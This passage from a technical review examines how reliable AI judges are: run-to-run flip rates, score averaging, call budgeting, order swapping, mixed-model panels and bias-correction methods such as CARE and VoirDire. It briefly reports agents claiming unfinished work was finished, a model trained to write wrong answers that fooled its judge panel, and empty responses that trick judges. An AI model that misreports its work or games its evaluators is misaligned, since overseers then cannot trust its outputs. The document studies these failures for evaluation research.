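To see how fast larger votes settle, Yagubyan drew K of the stored verdicts at random, took their majority, and repeated this 500 times for each K. Plotting the share of matches against K gives a reliability curve. It rises quickly at first and then flattens:

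| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with flip rates below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with flip rates of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

In the paper's full results, 15 runs reach only a 90% match on high-variance questions, and 50 runs don't reach 95%. The abstract makes it sound as if 15 runs reach 95% on those questions, because it gives 11 runs as the average needed for a 95% match, "rising to 15 for high-variance questions".

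The figure of 11 runs doesn't reliably show how many runs any one question needs, because it averages questions that settle at once with others that hardly settle at all. The 15 unstable questions had a mean flip rate of 23.6%. If all 15 had had that flip rate and only two possible verdicts, five votes would have been enough for a 90% match and nine for 95%. The much larger numbers in the table come from the few questions where the judge was almost evenly split.

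For those questions, the reference verdict is unreliable too. When a judge is evenly split, its vote share over 50 runs has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so another 50 runs could easily reverse a 27–23 result. Calling such a comparison a tie makes more sense than continuing to sample.

With ten runs per question at temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still split evenly on one question.

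It is not entirely clear whether the paper counts flips by response or by position, because it uses "A" both for GPT-4o-mini's response and for the response shown first, which can differ when the order is random. A low flip rate could therefore mean that the judge kept preferring the same response, or that it kept choosing the same position whichever response was there. The first reading is more likely, since the paper suggests that GPT-4o-mini's preference for A may partly be a preference for its own model family's writing.

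The study is also small, with only 29 tasks and two older judges from one company. Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality, which makes verdicts less stable than they would be on a more typical mix of responses.

### Firm verdicts and nearly equal scores

For pointwise scores, the usual measure of stability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items:

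$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between runs}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means every run gives an item the same score. Yagubyan found 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The scores of a single response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs. That is small on a 10-point scale, but the responses were all good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4, so the differences between items were small too. The same judges would have had a higher ICC on responses of mixed quality.

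If the noise is independent between runs, the ICC of an average of k scores follows from the ICC of one:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1+(k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 spaceflight solutions five times each. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the mean of five, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, averaging eight scores would raise GPT-4o-mini's ICC from 0.58 to about 0.92.

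Scores can have a high ICC and still be wrong, because the ICC counts a bias that recurs in every run as a difference between items. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ICC of 0.977 over three runs at temperature 0, with 94% of its scores identical, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with those of a second judge.

The pairwise verdicts in Yagubyan's study look much more decisive than the scores. The two responses' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet both judges usually picked the same winner. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose can produce a winner even when the responses differ little or not at all in quality.

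The evidence better supports a small difference between the responses than no difference. With 50 scores per response and this much noise, two responses of equal quality would differ by about 0.1 points on average, so the observed gaps are larger than chance would produce. The paper's significance test found no difference, but it checked whether one model's responses scored higher across all the tasks. It would miss the differences if A were clearly better on half of the tasks and B on the other half.

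A judge that sees both responses at once can also notice differences that are lost when it scores each one separately in whole numbers near the top of the scale. With a gap of 0.36 points between the average scores and a standard deviation of 0.6, scoring each response once would put them in the judge's usual order only about two thirds of the time, while the pairwise verdicts were much more consistent.

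A firm verdict means the judge's preference is consistent, but the preference may still be tiny. This matters if a developer converts vote shares into rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula. A response that wins 49 of 50 votes gets a reward 3.9 higher than its rival's, even if the judge's scores for the two differ by only a fraction of a point.

### Larger studies with newer judges

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four newer judges ten times each at temperature 0 on thousands of comparisons. The main benchmarks were Arena-Hard, with 500 user prompts, and AlpacaEval 2, with 805. Ten models answered every prompt, and the judges compared each answer with one from a fixed older model.

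Ayyagari defines the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. An 8–2 split over ten runs has a flip rate of 20% by Yagubyan's definition and 36% by Ayyagari's, because 16 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree.

| Judge at temperature 0 | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
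| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |

The instability was again concentrated in a minority of items. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed, as would happen if every split from 9–1 to 5–5 were about equally common. If they were, Gemini's flip rate by Yagubyan's definition would be about 3.5%, between the 2.8% and 7.9% for the older judges at temperature 0.

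Haiku's flip rate depends heavily on the items. It was 2.9% in a pilot test on 80 prompts, where Haiku compared two closely related Gemini models, and 0.13% in the main test, where the opponent was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The output format also changed between the tests, but easier comparisons probably explain much of the drop. These rates may be too low, because the cloud service could have returned some stored answers instead of running the judge again.

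Smaller tests with other judges gave widely varying results. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 774 cases in which an AI agent had left work unfinished and classified whether the agent admitted this, left it out or claimed to have finished. All eight runs agreed in 91.1% of the cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

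A judge's choice of the best candidate can be unstable even when its scores are fairly repeatable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the versions, but the top-scoring version, or set of tied versions, was the same in all three rounds for only 41% of the tables. The choice is less stable because it depends on all eight scores, and noise in any of them can change it.

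### A verdict can settle differently under another prompt

Running one prompt many times shows the judge's usual verdict for that wording. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since each majority came from only 20 runs and some of the questions were close.

*JudgeSense* (2026) allows for this by comparing each judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement across repeats of the same wording. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four of the benchmark's tasks. Agreement fell by 0.181 on the task with ordered ratings and by at most 0.057 on the others.

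In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) used more than a million judgments to divide the probability that two randomly chosen runs disagree into parts due to the prompt, the order of the responses, the interaction between prompt and order, and randomness. When they lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge from 1 to 0, the random part fell from 35.4 percentage points to 0.6, but the part due to the prompt rose from 1.1 to 5.4.

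To see why the rise occurs, suppose a judge that writes only its verdict picks A in 60% of its runs with one prompt and in 40% with another. At a temperature near 0, it will almost always pick A with the first prompt and B with the second, so the two prompts give steady but contradictory verdicts.

A majority vote over many runs at temperature 1 has the same effect, since the majority will be A with the first prompt and B with the second. Dividing the runs between the two prompts would give an even split, which describes this judge's behavior more accurately. A developer planning ten runs may learn more from using ten wordings once each than from repeating one wording ten times.

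### Giving more samples to noisier responses

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among many responses so that the largest error in any response's mean score is as small as possible. Averaging n scores with variance σ² leaves a squared error of about σ²/n, so responses whose scores vary more should get more calls.

If the variances are known, the method always gives the next call to the response with the largest σ²/n. Each response ends up with a share of the calls in proportion to its variance:

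$$n_i \approx B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

where B is the total number of calls. For example, take 100 calls and ten responses, of which nine have a variance of 0.25 and one has a variance of 4:

| Response | Calls, divided equally | Typical error | Calls, by variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine stable ones | 10 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| The noisy one | 10 | 0.63 | 64 | 0.25 |

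The method reduces the worst error from 0.63 to 0.25 but slightly increases the errors on the stable responses. If all ten responses were equally noisy, it would divide the calls equally and offer no improvement.

In practice nobody knows the variances in advance, so the full method, ROBIN-HOOD, estimates them as it goes:

1. It scores every response the same number of times as a warm-up.
2. It estimates each response's variance from those scores, then raises the estimate to allow for the small sample.
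3. It gives the next call to the response with the largest raised variance divided by its number of calls so far.
4. It updates the estimates and repeats the third step until the calls run out.

The method raises the variance estimates because a noisy response might, by chance, get the same score several times in the warm-up. Its estimated variance would then be close to zero, and the method might collect too few further judgments of it.

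Saha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the mean scores are within this distance of the true ones:

$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{B}\,\log\frac{4KB}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here K is the number of responses, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The proof assumes normally distributed noise and no bias. If the judge is biased, the guarantee covers only the distance to the judge's own average.

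The guarantee also doesn't cover the paper's experiments, which used about 20 warm-up calls per response. For 1,000 responses, a budget of 50,000 calls and the δ of 0.007 that Saha and colleagues chose, the theorem requires about 385 warm-up calls per response, which would total nearly eight times the whole budget.

A simulation compared ROBIN-HOOD, a method for dividing a fixed number of judge calls, with equal division. It used 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano each rated every response 30 times on each quality, and the simulation drew from these stored ratings. With 50,000 calls, the worst error in GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores was 0.413 with equal division and 0.265 with ROBIN-HOOD. With 100,000 calls, equal division still had a worst error of 0.291.

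Saha and colleagues say that their method, ROBIN-HOOD, needs about half as many calls as equal division for the same error. This holds in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In the other four, ROBIN-HOOD's error with 50,000 calls was 6% to 22% higher than equal division's with 100,000. With a poor choice of δ, ROBIN-HOOD was no better than equal division at 50,000 calls.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several judges with different prices. For each response, it is best to spend everything on the judge with the lowest price multiplied by variance. The paper also shows that the right division of calls depends on the goal. To minimize the total squared error instead of the worst error, calls should be proportional to the standard deviation, so the noisy response in the example would get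 about 31 calls instead of 64.

Lee and colleagues' rule for choosing a judge depends on all the judges being unbiased. A judge that gave every response a 7 would have no variance, so the rule would always pick it. In their test on HelpSteer2, the error stopped falling before it reached zero, and they suggest that the judges' average scores may differ from the consensus scores used as the truth.

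A developer also doesn't need precise scores to pick a winner. If a response with a noisy score is four points behind the leader, measuring it more exactly won't change the choice. The judge in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) therefore checks every candidate once, then prioritizes uncertain checks that could change the final ranking.

### Stopping when the leader is clear

*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proposes stopping once the remaining votes can't change the winner, which is the safest way to save calls. If the plan is nine votes and the first five all favor A, the other four can be skipped. The result always matches the full vote, but even when the votes are unanimous, five of the nine calls are needed. The rule saves less with summed scores from 1 to 10, because a single sample can change the gap between two responses by nine points.

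Stopping earlier requires accepting some risk of settling on the wrong verdict. Stopping as soon as three votes agree would be too risky, because the first three votes agree a quarter of the time even when a judge is evenly split. *ConSol* (2025) uses a sequential probability ratio test, which calculates after each vote how many times more likely the votes are under a clear lead than under an even split. If a clear lead means 75% to 25%, each vote for the leader multiplies this ratio by 1.5, and each vote against halves it. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test stops in the leader's favor when the ratio reaches 19, which takes eight votes if they all favor the leader.

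The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two leading verdicts, so a 55–45 split takes about 270 votes to settle with 95% probability, compared with 65 for a 60–40 split. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a rule that can refuse to answer when the budget looks too small. On GSM8K, the rule used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight and refused to answer 18.8% of the questions. Those votes were on math answers, but an AI judge could use the same kind of refusal to declare a tie or ask a person. The paper tested a version with no proven limit on its errors, because the version with a proven limit would need far more samples than were available.

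All these rules are designed to find the judge's most common verdict, so sampling stops soonest when the judge is consistent, even if it is consistently wrong. The calls saved are then used on close comparisons, where the choice may matter least.

Even more of the repeats may be unnecessary if the goal is to compare models rather than judge single responses. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a rule from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling an item once its estimate is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation of 200 items with ten planned runs each, the rule removed 57% to 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions.

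Extra judge calls may be more useful on new items than on repeated judgments of the same ones. In Ayyagari's tests, none of the four judges' verdicts on whether a model beat the fixed opponent overall changed between runs, although the top three models in Claude Sonnet 4.5's Arena-Hard ranking differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Most of the uncertainty came from having only 500 prompts. Even with no randomness in the judge, five to seven of the nine neighboring pairs in the ten-model ranking would have been too close to separate, and the judge's randomness added at most one more.

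## Tests of which biases survive aggregation

Besides position bias, AI judges are known for length bias, leniency and self-preference. Length bias is a preference for longer responses, whatever the extra words add. Leniency is a tendency to give high scores or accept wrong answers. Self-preference is a preference for the judge's own answers or for the style of its own model family.

Running the same judge again on the same input leaves most of these biases in place. Swapping the order of the responses can cancel position bias. Some models are lenient and others strict, so averaging over different models cancels much of that bias. The biases that most models share are the hardest to remove, because votes alone don't show whether a response is better or the models share a bias toward it.

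### Resampling one judge

Yang and colleagues tested resampling by running each judge several times at temperature 0.7 and taking the majority verdict. They used LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs designed to mislead judges. The judges came from two model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and MiniMax's M2 series.

The error correlation ρ between runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. If ρ is 0.95 and a judge is right about half the time, two of its runs disagree on only 2.5% of the pairs, so voting rarely changes the judgment. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The increase from one vote to five was eight pairs, and accuracy remained slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

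The beta-binomial formula, which allows for correlated errors, predicted the accuracy of every jury made up of repeated runs to within two percentage points.

A judge can repeat its mistakes because it is biased or because it can't tell which response follows the instructions, so a high error correlation doesn't show that bias is the cause. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested for particular biases. Swapping the two responses changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. They measured length bias by padding responses with harmless filler, and got 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

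These bias tests used single verdicts at a temperature of 0.1, not votes. But at such a low temperature, a judge's verdict is usually close to the one it would give most often, so a vote with the responses in a fixed order would probably keep most of these biases.

A better judge helped far more than extra votes. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. Among the eight judges, the more accurate ones also tended to reverse fewer verdicts when the order changed (a correlation of −0.957), although even the best reversed some.

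#### Do these results apply to summed scores?

The correlations don't apply to summed scores. Yang and colleagues' judges only named a winner, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one and there were no ties to break. Much of the benefit of averaging GPT-5.4's scores came from breaking ties, and pairwise votes can't measure that benefit.

There is a similar correlation for scores, however. If a score is the true quality plus a bias b plus noise with variance σ², the correlation between the errors of two runs, taken across many responses, is

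$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(b)}{\text{Var}(b)+\sigma^2}$$

The noise in GPT-5.4's scores on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. If we assume that its bias varied between responses with a standard deviation of one point, ρ would be 0.92. A judge that was equally lenient toward every response would have no variance in b, so ρ doesn't measure uniform leniency, which doesn't affect rankings.

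Summing can therefore settle close comparisons, where the gap between two responses is small compared with the noise. It doesn't help when a bias is larger than the true gap.

### Inputs that reliably mislead a judge

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied responses with no real content that judges often accept as correct. It found that majority voting doesn't reliably protect a judge from them and can make the problem worse.

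Both outcomes fit Condorcet's theorem, because voting makes a mistake less common if the judge makes it in a minority of its runs and more common if the judge makes it in most of them.

Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty responses, labeled as wrong, to a judge's training data, and its acceptance of such responses fell almost to zero. The retrained judge agreed with human graders about as well as before.

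Changing the judging procedure can also help. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge that had been easily misled by wrong answers accepted only 1.2% of them when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was shown. The test had only 128 items, but the improvement suggests the judge had been relying too much on the answer in front of it. Running the original procedure more times would have repeated that mistake.

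### Swapping the order of the responses

Position bias is the easiest bias to cancel, because a developer can change a response's position without changing the response. Suppose a judge scores responses A and B together, and whichever comes first gets an extra 0.8 points. Without this bias, the judge's average scores would be 6.5 for A and 7.0 for B.

| Order | A's average score | B's average score | B's lead |
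|---|---|---|---|
| A first in every sample | 7.3 | 7.0 | −0.3 |
| B first in every sample | 6.5 | 7.8 | +1.3 |
| Half the samples in each order | 6.9 | 7.4 | +0.5 |

Suppose response B is better than response A by 0.5, but the judge adds a bonus of more than 0.5 to whichever response comes first. If A always comes first, taking more samples makes it more certain that A will win. If each response comes first in half the samples, both get the same bonus on average, and B keeps its lead of 0.5.

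When there are few samples, showing each response first in exactly half of them is better than randomizing the order. With eight randomly ordered samples, there is a 29% chance that one of the responses comes first six or more times. A six-to-two split shifts the gap by 0.4 points, which is nearly enough to hide B's lead.

The bias cancels completely only if first place adds the same amount to both responses' scores. If it adds 0.8 points to A but only 0.2 to B, A keeps a net bonus of 0.3 points after averaging, which reduces B's lead to 0.2.

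Swapping is less useful when the judge only names a winner. A judge that always picks the first response gives each response one vote, which produces a tie. The tie avoids a confident mistake and makes the uncertainty visible, but it doesn't show which response is better. If ties earn half credit, swapping doesn't raise accuracy either, because the judge was right in exactly one of the two orders. Taking several samples in each order can recover some of the lost information. If A wins 60% of the votes when it comes first and B wins 90% when it comes first, B has the majority overall.

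### Varying the prompt, the scale or the model

A developer can also vary the judge's instructions, its scoring scale or the model itself between samples. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared these options using ten recent models. In one part of the study, the judges rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each. Combining the ten models with three prompts and four scales gave 120 judge designs, whose scores were compared with human ratings. The table shows how much a judge's average bias changed, in points on a scale from 1 to 7, when only one element of the design changed.

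| What changed | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 |

For toxicity, the scale mattered more than the model, although Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variation. Most of the scale's effect came from a single scale, −3 to 3, which led judges to overrate toxicity. Without that scale, the toxicity judges differed by only 0.07 points on average. Varying the scale can therefore add bias instead of canceling it.

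The direction of the bias depended most on the model. Each model tended to err in the same direction on both tasks, either too high or too low, so changing one model's prompt or scale may not cancel its bias. Averaging three different models reduced the average deviation from the human scores by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. If the models' biases had been independent and centered on zero, the reduction would have been about 42%, so these biases were mostly specific to each model.

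The second part of the study was about leniency. The judges saw 600 difficult questions, each with a model's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether the two matched. All the designs were at least 92.7% accurate, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Changing the model shifted this share by an average of 23 percentage points.

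| What changed | Verdicts that changed, all items | Verdicts that changed, 47 ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Prompt | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% |

Changing the reasoning effort had no measurable effect on accuracy or leniency, so many of the verdicts that changed with it probably reflected noise between runs. Changing the prompt altered only slightly more verdicts than changing the effort did. Changing the model altered many more, especially on ambiguous items.

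This part of the study can't reveal mistakes that nearly all the judges share, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the verdict of at least 90% of the designs as correct for 553 of the 600 items. They checked only the other 47 by hand.

#### How much of the error comes from the choice of judge?

Zhu and colleagues calculated how much each source of variation contributes to a model's average benchmark score. If there are n questions, m answers to each question, and K judges drawn from a pool of P, the variance of the average score is

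$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{question}} + \frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{m} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{mK}\right) + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}$$

The terms represent differences between questions, differences between a model's answers to the same question, leftover variation (including the judge's noise), and differences in leniency between judges. Adding questions reduces the first three terms but not the last, which depends only on how many of the pool's judges are used.

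With one judge from a pool of five scoring one answer to each of 80 MT-Bench questions, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance and the residual for 2% to 3%. Resampling the same judge can reduce only the noise in the residual, so even unlimited resampling would have removed at most 3% of the variance.

These percentages exaggerate the problem for rankings, because a judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change the models' order. But a single judge's bias could differ by about 1.7 points from one model to another, partly because judges such as Qwen 2.5 7B favored their own answers.

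Zhu and colleagues' solution, CyclicJudge, assigns judges in rotation so that each grades an equal share of a model's answers. This costs no more than using a single judge. Rotation reduced the variance by roughly 30% compared with picking a judge at random for each answer, with five judge calls per question.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the rotation eliminates judge bias exactly, but they define bias as a judge's distance from the five judges' average. If all five overrate long answers by one point, the average does too, and the method counts that point as quality.

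CyclicJudge is also designed for comparing models over many answers. A developer choosing between two responses should have every judge score both, because otherwise a lenient judge might score one and a strict judge the other.

### Mixed-model panels

Different models have different training data and quirks, so a panel of them should make more varied mistakes than repeated runs of one model. Some evidence supports this. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that panels of smaller, diverse models did better than a single large judge on six datasets. Vaugrante and Hagendorff add that the panels showed less self-preference and cost less.

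Kohli's own results are less encouraging. Nine judges from seven model families labeled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in the third they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took their majority label as correct.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Shortfall from independent voting |
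|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |

The panel was no better than its best member, but it beat the average member. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, and the panel scored 4.5 points higher. A panel is therefore useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, though one with enough labeled examples to find out may do better with that judge alone.

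The judges often made the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On the 319 items where the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, rather than the 99.99% expected from independent errors. The judges also shared a bias toward "contradiction", which made up about half of their labels on the items all nine got wrong but was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole set.

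Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous items rather than poor judgment. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and a strict reading of a sentence can be reasonable even if most people read it loosely. But Kohli's comparable estimate for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panel, so the models' errors overlapped more than people's did.

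*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, tested a panel of 21 judge configurations that combined different models and prompts. The panel did better than any single member, but it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

Error correlations allow a rough comparison of the studies. The last column shows the maximum number of independent votes that such judges could be equivalent to, however many are used, when measuring average accuracy.

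| Source of the votes | Error correlation | Maximum effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of a Qwen3 judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Repeated runs of a MiniMax judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66–0.71 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Configurations from one model family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Configurations from different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.33–0.39 | 2.6–3.0 |

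The tasks differ, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but mixing model families clearly reduces the correlation without coming close to independence. Yang and colleagues also found that their mixed juries did worse than they would have if the votes had been independent.

Panels are also vulnerable to responses that exploit a shared weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model trained to satisfy three judges at once learned to write wrong answers that all three approved. After training, the panel accepted 73% of the model's wrong answers, up from 41%. A judge that wasn't used in the training accepted 85%, up from 56%. The model's accuracy didn't change.

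### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

With one judge, a response with a true quality of 8 and no bias gets the same distribution of scores as a response with a true quality of 7 and a one-point bias in its favor, so more samples from that judge won't help distinguish them.

Several judges provide more information, since a bias may affect them differently. But Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that agreement still isn't enough without further assumptions. Suppose that q is a response's quality and c is its length, both measured relative to the average, and that they vary independently with the same normal distribution. Two judges might then give these scores:

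$$x_1 = \frac{q+c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{q-c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

One judge likes length and the other dislikes it, so length cancels in their average and only quality remains. Now suppose instead that both judges like length, and that they respond to quality in opposite ways:

$$x_1 = \frac{c+q}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{c-q}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The average now measures only length. But the two pairs of judges produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so someone who sees only the scores can't rule out the second pair, even if it seems far-fetched. To separate quality from bias, a developer has to assume something about the judges or get more evidence.

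### Modeling shared errors

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, rely on an assumption. Their method treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality, hidden factors that influence several judges, and noise. It estimates these from the pattern of correlations between judges in three steps:

1. It separates direct links between particular judges from the effects of a few hidden factors that influence many of them.
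2. It takes the strongest hidden factor to be quality and treats the others as biases.
3. It weights the judges according to how strongly they respond to the quality factor.

The method needs no correct labels. On six datasets with numerical scores, its error was on average 17% lower than a plain average's and 13% lower than a majority vote's. On a set of peer reviews, one hidden factor had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so the method can detect something like length bias.

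The result depends on the second step. If length influences the judges more than quality does, the method will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges with the strongest length bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to check which factor represents quality.

CARE also comes in two versions, and it isn't always obvious which to use. On a dataset of preferences between Reddit replies, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote. A majority vote of the panel accepted 44% to 67% of deliberately worthless answers, depending on the type. The better version of CARE rejected all the answers of two types but still accepted 37% to 50% of the other four.

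Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence between votes directly. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighboring magnets align. If J_j is 1 when judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label y, is

$$P(J \mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big)$$

Here h describes each judge's own tendency to vote yes, and W describes how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote yes together. A rule that assumes independence counts two judges who always agree as two pieces of evidence, while this model can count them as little more than one.

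If the links between judges are the same whatever the true label is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that allow for the overlap. If the links depend on the label, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested both versions with six judges on three tasks:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same links for both labels | Ising model, different links |
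|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are much larger than those in Kohli's tests, where more sophisticated rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Kohli tried only methods that weight judges by their accuracy or estimate each judge's typical errors, so those results don't rule out a gain from modeling the links between judges. The Ising models also had 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items to learn from, which a developer may not have for a new task.

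Neither CARE nor the Ising model can correct repeated runs of a single judge, because both learn from differences between judges.

### Measuring bias with altered inputs

Shin and Sala developed VoirDire to get evidence that agreement among the judges can't provide. The method changes something that shouldn't affect the score, such as a response's formatting, wording or position, and has the same judges score both versions. If the quality stays the same, any consistent change in the scores is a bias.

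For each altered response, the method records the change in every judge's score as a vector Δ. It then averages the products of these changes over all the altered responses to get a matrix G, which shows how strongly the judges react and which of them react together. After reducing the parts of the scores that react most, it chooses the judges' weights w to maximize

$$\frac{\text{Var}(w^\top \tilde{x})}{w^\top G\, w + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2}$$

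where x̃ is the vector of adjusted scores and λ is a constant that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The top of the fraction favors weights that distinguish between responses, and the bottom penalizes weights that react to the irrelevant changes.

Shin and Sala compared VoirDire with majority voting, averaging, CARE and other methods on 12 datasets, and VoirDire did best on 11. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 60.5% for the best alternative and 57.7% for a majority vote. Relative to the best alternative, it reduced the error on scoring tasks by an average of 7.4% and raised accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 2.2 points. It used 32 altered responses for each type of change, but eight were enough for most of the gain on scoring tasks.

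In a more direct test, Shin and Sala measured how far adding decorative formatting or references to an answer moved the combined score. Formatting moved a plain average by 0.51 points, CARE's score by 0.42 and VoirDire's by 0.30. References moved them by 0.33, 0.29 and 0.23. CARE and VoirDire both reduced the two biases relative to a plain average, but neither eliminated them.

VoirDire had an advantage in the comparison because it used labeled examples to choose the types of changes and set the strength of the correction. It also depends on someone first suspecting a bias, although the corrections carried over fairly well to related changes. Corrections based on other kinds of formatting kept 72% to 81% of the benefit against decorative formatting.

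A bigger problem is that some changes made to test for bias also affect quality. Shortening an answer may remove a useful explanation, so a judge that then gives the answer a lower score isn't necessarily biased. Position is the easiest bias to isolate, since swapping two responses leaves both texts unchanged.

VoirDire can't improve the rankings of a single judge, because there are no weights to adjust and shrinking all the scores equally doesn't change their order. But a developer with one judge can still use altered inputs to measure a bias. If padding a response with filler raises its score by half a point on average, the developer knows to change the prompt or adjust the scores.

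### Detecting unanimous mistakes

If a panel's bias can't be corrected, it would still help to know which verdicts to distrust. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a risk score called SCUR for this purpose. It needs no correct labels and combines three warning signs:

- U is high when the panel as a whole has no clear preference.
- C is high when individual judges are unsure or when their confidence doesn't fit the other judges' responses.
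- S is high when the judges' preferences depend on the order of the responses or the wording of the criteria.

The method converts each sign into a percentile z between 0 and 1, based on other items from the same benchmark, and combines them:

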